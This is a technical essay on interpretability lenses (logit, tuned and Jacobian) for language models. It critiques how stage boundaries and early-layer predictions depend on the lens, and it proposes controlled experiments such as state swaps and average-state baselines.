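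Models' final predictions depend more on token frequency when the context is less informative. Liu and colleagues found that the final state of Llama-3.2-3B points further along the token-frequency direction after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the". In a smaller Llama model, this component shrank over the course of coherent passages but stayed large when they shuffled each passage's tokens. But these measurements cover only the final state. In early layers, the logit lens gives common tokens too little probability, which suggests that the state doesn't yet contain this component in a form the unembedding can read. The tuned lens's offset can supply it.

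The lens's top prediction switches between several tokens, so the lens isn't constant, despite the 75% figure. But a mostly constant lens could also switch, because common tokens have similar average probabilities. If the average output gives the comma 5% and "the" 4%, the comma's logit is only 0.22 higher, and small differences between states can decide which token comes first.

These switches carry information if the guesses match the final token more often than they would by chance. About 80% of the first-layer guesses from the ten most common tokens later change, so about 20% match. If the guesses were unrelated to the text, they would match no more often than the single most common final token occurs. That token would have to make up a fifth of all final guesses to explain the result, which is unlikely when ten tokens together make up a third. The lens therefore seems to extract some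 useful information even here, possibly just the current token.

The paper's appendix gives three arguments that common tokens dominate early predictions because of the early states, not the lens. First, the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability in early layers as the model's final output does, so it does not inflate the average probability of common tokens. But this shows only that the lens has low vocabulary bias, and the best constant lens has none.

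The second argument is that the translators for all layers use the same training loss, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. This is good evidence that early states contain less information the translator can use. It doesn't show that those states contain a guess based on frequency, because a lens would also rely more on its offset when the state contained less usable information.

For the third control, the researchers trained a new tuned lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers, so frequent training updates can't be the only reason it ranks high. The control may be stricter than it looks. If the researchers scaled down only that one term of the KL divergence, the best constant lens would give "the" a probability of about 0.005% instead of 5%, because moving its probability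 to other tokens would lower the loss.

But the other common tokens kept their full weight, and "the" could have risen with them. Liu and colleagues found that the unembedding's rows are ordered roughly by token frequency along one direction. An offset that raises the comma and "of" along this direction also raises "the". Reducing the weight of all the common tokens at once would be a stronger control, but it would not show whether the predictions depend on the text.

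The same problem affects the paper's finding that models predict function words earlier than nouns and verbs. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reach it near layer 20. A lens that always predicted "the" would be correct from the first layer whenever the final token is "the", but never when it is a noun. Some of the difference may therefore come from the offset rather than from how much computation each kind of word needs.

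The causal tests by Belrose and colleagues are better at detecting a constant lens, because changing the state would have no effect on its readout. However, stimulus-response alignment doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a lens whose readout comes almost entirely from the offset could still score well if its tiny changes had the right pattern. The group's transfer results are also weaker evidence in early layers, since a mostly constant translator would work on neighboring layers whether or not their encodings were similar.

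### Experiments that would settle the question

Baselines and swapped states could distinguish three possibilities. Swapping states means giving the lens a state from another position at the same layer, then comparing the readout with the model's output at the original position.

| Test | Lens ignores the state | Lens reads only the current token | Lens also reads earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
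| Loss compared with the model's average output | No lower | Lower | Lower |
| Loss compared with the best current-token guess | Higher | No lower | Can be lower |
| Swap in a state from a random position | No effect | Loss rises | Loss rises |
| Swap in a state with the same current token | No effect | No effect | Loss rises |

The swap between positions with the same current token is the most useful of these because it doesn't require a good current-token predictor. Unlike the shuffling in Liu and colleagues' control, it also leaves the text unchanged, so the model's own prediction stays the same.

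Researchers should also repeat the offset-removal test on open models, but with one change. Hidden states at a layer share a large average component, which the matrix can turn into a second constant. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can use a direction with a steady value in this way. With $\mu$ for the layer's average state, the translator's output is

$$A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell = A_\ell(h_\ell - \mu) + (A_\ell\mu + b_\ell)$$

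Only the first term depends on the text. Yan and colleagues write the best affine prediction under squared error in the same form, as the average output plus a linear function of the state's difference from its mean. Replacing every state with $\mu$ while keeping the offset would reveal what the lens predicts without information about the text. Removing the offset alone can't show this, as the missing-constant example shows.

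Training a lens with an offset but no matrix would measure what the matrix adds. Researchers could test whether training keeps the matrix close to the identity by training translators for one model from several starting points, with and without weight decay, until the loss stops falling. Both experiments would need new training runs, but the swaps and the average-state test could use the translators already available for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models.

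## How stage boundaries move when the lens is changed

Researchers often divide a network into stages by finding the layer at which a lens's readouts change, but that layer depends heavily on the lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, intermediate concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 start to appear at about 38% of depth with the Jacobian lens and at about 62% with the logit lens. A stage boundary placed where these concepts first appear would therefore move by about a quarter of the network's depth, although the hidden states are the same.

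Two lenses can also mark different events at the same depth. On the two-step question about Mars, a researcher using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model has its answer by 38% of the model's depth, while one using only the Jacobian lens might conclude that it has just started processing the question at that point.

Even for a single pair of lenses, the boundary depends on the measure. Between about 38% and 58% of depth, the average cosine similarity between the Jacobian lens's directions and the logit lens's rises from near zero to around 0.7. In this range, their top tokens still rarely match, and the KL divergence between their readouts stays near its peak. The readouts converge only after 60% of depth, later than the directions do. A cosine similarity of 0.7 leaves about half of each direction's squared length unshared, which is enough to change which of many thousands of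 tokens ranks first.

### The three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" band and a late "motor" band, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of depth. They think the middle band holds concepts that the model can report and reason with, while the last band prepares the next token. In one experiment, they asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence containing the word "crookedly". At the token "ook", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" across a range of middle layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final ones.

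The boundaries come from the lens itself. For each layer, the researchers recorded how similar every token's direction is to every other token's, then compared these patterns between all pairs of layers. The layers fell into three blocks. Four other statistics changed at about the same depths:

| Statistic of the Jacobian lens | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top tokens include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
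| How strongly the scores peak on a few tokens | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls toward chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the directions span | Small | Large | Larger still |

The 38% figure is approximate. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points apart, so the change could start anywhere between the layer at 33% and the one at 38%. They note that this sampling makes the blocks look sharper than they are. In some other models, the transition is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks.

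They also warn that the bands could be artifacts of the lens, since noisy early readouts don't show that the early layers are empty. Agreement between the statistics is only weak evidence against this, because they all describe the same lens. If a change to an early state affected the last states differently in every text, averaging would cancel most of these effects and leave only a few shared directions. The lens's token directions would then occupy a small part of the stream and its readouts would be noisy, as in the early band, even if the early states were full of content.

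The late boundary depends less on the choice of lens, since all three readouts converge there. Some convergence is guaranteed, because the logit lens gives exactly the model's output at the last layer and the Jacobian approaches the identity, but the depth at which it happens is not fixed in advance, so it is evidence about the model. Gurnee and colleagues still call their choice of 92% somewhat post hoc. They have no independent definition that separates a concept the model is using from a word it is about to output, and next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band too.

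The middle band is not uniform either. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the implied concept between 38% and 54% of depth had little effect on Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% made Claude less likely to name the concept under either instruction.

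The experiment measured the model's answers on 63 items rather than a readout, though the direction came from the lens. It suggests that the same direction has different effects early and late in the band. A researcher interested in this difference could reasonably draw another boundary somewhere between 54% and 75%.

### Three phases from the shape of the translators

Lombardo and colleagues studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and also found three stages, but with a different method and different boundaries. They trained tuned lenses and analyzed the translators' matrices rather than the words the lenses produce. Each matrix is the identity plus a learned correction. For each layer, they found the hidden-state directions to which this correction responds most strongly and compared them with those of the next layer.

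The comparison uses the angles between the two sets of directions. If each set has $k$ directions and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are the principal angles between the spaces they span, the similarity is

$$\text{RSS}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

For example, two planes that meet in a line at 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so their similarity is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, compared with 1 for identical planes.

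The similarity between neighboring layers rises with depth, levels off and then falls. The researchers placed one boundary in each half of this curve, at the point where it bends most relative to a straight line. The three resulting phases cover, on average, 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of depth. The researchers suggest that the model collects candidate tokens in the first phase, raises one above the others in the second, and converts it into a form that the unembedding can decode in the third.

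This procedure finds two boundaries in any smooth hump. For example, the parabola $s(x) = 4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the fraction of depth, peaks at $x = 1/2$. The line from its start to its peak is $2x$, and the gap between the curve and the line is $2x - 4x^2$, which is largest at $x = 1/4$. By symmetry, the other boundary is at $x = 3/4$. The parabola has no special layers, but it gives phases of 25%, 50% and 25% of depth, fairly close to the reported result.

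Lombardo and colleagues show that single-humped curves fit their data well and that the boundaries vary little with the number of directions they keep. Neither result rules out this problem, because a parabola would pass both tests.

How the phases change with model size is better evidence. If the same smooth hump simply stretched to fit a deeper network, each phase would keep its share of the layers. This is how many layers each phase gains per extra layer of depth:

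| Phase | Stretched parabola | Qwen2.5 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

In Qwen2.5, nearly all the extra layers go to the second phase, which a stretched hump can't explain. In OLMo2, the third phase also grows more slowly than the total number of layers, but the first phase grows roughly in proportion to it. The researchers' claim that the first phase takes a nearly fixed number of layers therefore rests mostly on Qwen2.5, and each family contributes only a few models.

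They conclude that deeper models use most of their extra layers to choose among candidates. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) similarly found that deeper models use their additional layers for finer adjustments.

Researchers could not repeat this analysis with the logit lens, because its correction is zero at every layer and has no directions to compare. The tuned lens may also affect the last phase. The final layer needs no correction, so the learned correction should shrink in the layers near it. Random variation in training could then determine more of the correction's strongest directions, which would lower the similarity between neighboring layers even without a distinct change in the model. Retraining the lenses on different random samples of text would show how much of the drop in similarity is noise.

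Some measurements that don't use the translators do support the phases. The hidden states spread over more directions through the first phase, with a peak near the first boundary, and then stay roughly stable, except for a modest dip in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the third phase, layers' updates grow by up to ten times. They also line up with the stream more than in the other phases in all eight models, and concentrate on fewer directions in seven. Lombardo and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, since they did not change the states to see what each phase does.

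### One threshold, two boundaries

The same models show how far a boundary can move when it depends on accuracy. Hit@1 for the two lenses was roughly:

| Phase | Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% to 20% | 0.01 | Rises to about 0.35 |
| Second | 20% to 79% | 0.03 to 0.10 | Rises to about 0.56 |
| Third | 79% to 100% | 0.30 to 0.50 | Keeps rising |

Suppose a researcher says that prediction begins where a lens first matches the final token at a given share of positions. These figures imply the following starting points:

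| Threshold | Start with the tuned lens | Start with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | First layer | About 20% of depth |
| 0.15 | First layer | About 79% of depth |
| 0.50 | Second phase | Close to the last layer |

The depths are approximate because the Hit@1 figures combine eight models, but the gap between the lenses is large at a threshold of 0.15. In a 64-layer network, prediction would begin at layer 1 with one lens and around layer 50 with the other.

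The tuned lens's accuracy also rises smoothly, without a jump at either geometric boundary. Any threshold on such a curve produces a boundary, but nothing in the curve marks that layer as the start of a stage, and a slightly different threshold moves it. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 0.3 to 1 over 64 layers, it would reach 0.4 at about layer 9 and 0.5 at about layer 18.

The late jump in the logit lens's accuracy is a better candidate for a real boundary, though not for the start of prediction. The unembedding is part of the model, so the final states must be in a form it can decode, and the jump shows when this form appears. Since the tuned lens succeeds much earlier, the jump suggests that the third phase mostly finishes a prediction built up over many layers and converts it to this form. The tuned lens's early accuracy may come partly from simple guesses based on the current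 token, so it doesn't show that most of the computation is finished by then.

### When a single answer settles

We can also find the layer at which the answer to a particular question settles, rather than dividing the whole network. Belrose and colleagues call this layer the example's prediction depth. They expected harder examples to need more layers, as earlier research had found in image classifiers. They measured difficulty separately, using 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find the training step after which its prediction for each example no longer changed.

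The rank correlation between this training step and prediction depth was:

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

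The tuned lens's average correlation is 0.49, against 0.32 for the logit lens. Most of that gap comes from QQP and QNLI; without those two tasks, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44. Perhaps more importantly, the tuned lens never gives a negative correlation, which would reverse the conclusion.

A bias toward one answer could explain the logit lens's erratic results. QQP and QNLI each have two possible answers. Suppose the lens favors "yes" through layer 30 regardless of the question. Examples whose final answer is "yes" then get a very low prediction depth, and those that end in "no" get a depth of about 30. The correlation would be negative if the "yes" examples happened to settle later in training and positive if they settled earlier, although the lens would be no better at measuring difficulty in the second case. Belrose and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the logit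 lens's lead on RTE, another task with two answers, could also come from bias rather than from a better measure of difficulty.

Neither measure requires the answer to be correct, so the result concerns when the model commits to an answer. The model scored only 21.4% on LogiQA, where random guessing among four options would give 25%, yet the tuned lens's correlation was still 0.498.

A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the depths themselves are accurate. If a lens placed every answer ten layers too early, the order of the examples and the correlation would stay the same. The tuned lens could therefore rank examples well by difficulty and still place all their boundaries at the wrong depth. This matters because a lens trained on the final output may well show an answer before the model has finished computing it.

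The measured depth also depends on how it is defined. If the top token is correct from layer 8 on except at layer 30, the prediction depth is 31 instead of 8. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* instead records the first layer at which the final token reaches a given rank. The researchers repeated their analysis with the last such layer and found a similar ordering of word types, but the depths themselves may still differ.

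### Stages that rest on one lens

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds features that describe the context. After about the halfway point, it turns these features into predictions, and at the end it sharpens them by removing information it no longer needs. The researchers describe the boundaries as fuzzy, and say that several stages can run at once and that individual tokens may go through them differently.

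Their evidence for the first stage doesn't depend on a lens. They deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones, without retraining, and measured the effect on the output. Most layers could be deleted individually with little harm, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic. Early layers also attend more to the previous five tokens, which fits the idea that these layers combine neighboring pieces of text. Deletion removes a layer's average contribution, so some of the damage could come from losing that constant. This can't explain the damage from swapping, which keeps both layers.

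The boundary between the second and third stages depends much more on the logit lens. Lad and colleagues applied the unembedding after every layer and found that the readouts moved very little toward the final prediction during the second stage. They inferred that the model is producing features there but not yet using them to predict a token. But the logit lens would give the same result if the early predictions were in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

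In Pythia 6.9B, one of the same models, the tuned lens puts the start of prediction in an earlier stage. Words such as "the" become its top prediction at around layer 5 of 32, although the translator's offset may partly explain this.

Lad and colleagues also count "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular tokens and become common in the second half of the network. These counts may not be fully independent evidence for the boundary, because researchers usually identify such neurons by multiplying their output weights by the unembedding. This method could miss early neurons that promote the same tokens in another encoding. Evidence of a shift from attention to feed-forward computation does not have this problem. Attention outputs are relatively large in early layers, while feed-forward outputs grow and peak near the end. This pattern supports a gradual change in how the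 model computes, but not a particular layer at which prediction starts.

The evidence for a separate last stage varies between models. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as disturbing the first layer, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust in general because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters. If so, sensitivity to deletion partly reflects how a model was trained, which limits its usefulness for locating stages.

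Other claims depend on the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used it to track answers to factual questions in Pythia 6.9B. In three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The researchers conclude that starting an answer takes more computation than continuing it.

This is plausible, but it partly reflects how easy the later tokens are to predict. After "New York", even a model that sees only the last word has a good chance of predicting "City". The result also comes from questions the model answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, multi-token facts no longer took more layers than single-token facts. As a check, the researchers measured how often each layer's top prediction matched the final token, but they used the tuned lens to decode those predictions too. If the tuned lens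 shows some kinds of answers too early, the check would have the same error.

### Blended words

Gurnee and colleagues tested their 38% boundary with a measurement that uses no lens. They took the embeddings of two countries, $e_A$ and $e_B$, and replaced the country in a sentence with a mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

One of the sentences was "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by the mixture. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in each case. At every layer, they measured how far the state had moved from the one for pure B toward the one for pure A. With $h_\alpha$ for the state at a given mixture, this share is

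$$\text{share}(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha-h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\|h_1-h_0\|^2}$$

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. For a mixture of the two, the share would be close to $\alpha$ if the state kept the mixture, and near 0 or 1 if the state had come to represent mostly one country.

In early layers, the share changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$. This is good evidence that the early boundary reflects a change in the hidden states, because the measurement doesn't involve the Jacobian, the unembedding or any training. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who found similarly sharp switches in middle layers when they varied the input gradually.

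The change is more gradual than a boundary at 38% suggests. The researchers also measured how much $\alpha$ must increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%. If the share is proportional to the mixture, this width is 0.8. The width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, so the layer at 38% is near the end of a change that spans about a fifth of the network.

The switch can narrow without a special layer. If every layer divided its width by 1.2, the width would fall from 0.8 to about 0.13 in ten layers. The better evidence for a boundary is that the switch stays about equally sharp in later layers. Narrowing at a constant rate would keep making it sharper, unless the width had already become too small to measure.

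The timing also depends on which part of the state we look at. For the width measurement, the researchers compared the part along the Jacobian lens's directions for the two countries with a remainder that had the strongest lens directions removed. The lens part sharpened somewhat earlier. When they looked at individual sentences with the most ambiguous mixture, the lens part had settled on one country in most sentences by about halfway through the network. The remainder was often still in between at that point, and caught up by the middle of the workspace band. A boundary based on the remainder would therefore come later than one based on the lens part.

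The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that the early band is empty, because the Jacobian lens can read some content there, at least the identity of a word already in the text. When the input was an ordinary country name, the country started to appear in the lens's readouts after only a few layers. An ambiguous mixture produced no such readout until about 38% depth. The boundary may therefore mark where the model resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word, rather than where it first has reportable content. Both could happen in the same layers, but the experiment tests only the resolution of ambiguity, and only for country names. It doesn't test the late boundary at 92%.

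### Swapping states between tasks

The state-swapping experiment in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tests a different boundary, the depth at which the form of a model's answer is set. After that depth, swapping in a state from a sentiment task makes the model answer "positive" or "negative" to a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with the options A to D.

The researchers compared this switch with an estimate from the tuned lens. The estimate is the first layer at which the lens's top four tokens are the four answer letters for MMLU, or its top two are "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment task. This layer was usually in the first half of the network. The estimate matched the switch in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B.

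In Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens put the boundary too late. The researchers explain that in the sentiment task, "neutral" stayed among the top two tokens even though it was not an allowed answer. In one example, it was still there at layers 27 and 28 of 32. On MMLU, a lowercase letter sometimes replaced a capital one. The model seems to have narrowed its predictions to the right kind of answer much earlier, but the strict rule required the top tokens to match the allowed answers exactly. A rule that accepted lowercase letters and "neutral" would have placed the boundary earlier with the same lens.

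The agreement in the other three models supports the tuned lens where it conflicts most with the logit lens. These models usually narrow a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens to a few valid options in the first half of their layers. That narrowing is progress toward a prediction, so it is harder to accept, at least for tasks like these, that the first half only builds features.

The switch may come well after the model first works out the answer format, because later layers can still attend to the original question and examples after the swap. If layers 5, 10 and 15 all wrote "answer with a letter" into the state, layers 10 and 15 could undo a swap made just after layer 5, and only a swap after layer 15 would change the answer. The experiment therefore finds the depth after which the remaining layers no longer restore the format.

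It also reveals little about how the model chooses among the options. The researchers describe the second half as "option reasoning" because the tuned lens's top option keeps changing there on MMLU. On the sentiment task in Pythia 6.9B, however, the lens favored "positive" on average until the last layer. This could be the model's own default or a bias in the translators. Swapping states between two MMLU questions with different correct letters would be a better test, since it would show the depth at which the model's choice follows the swapped state.
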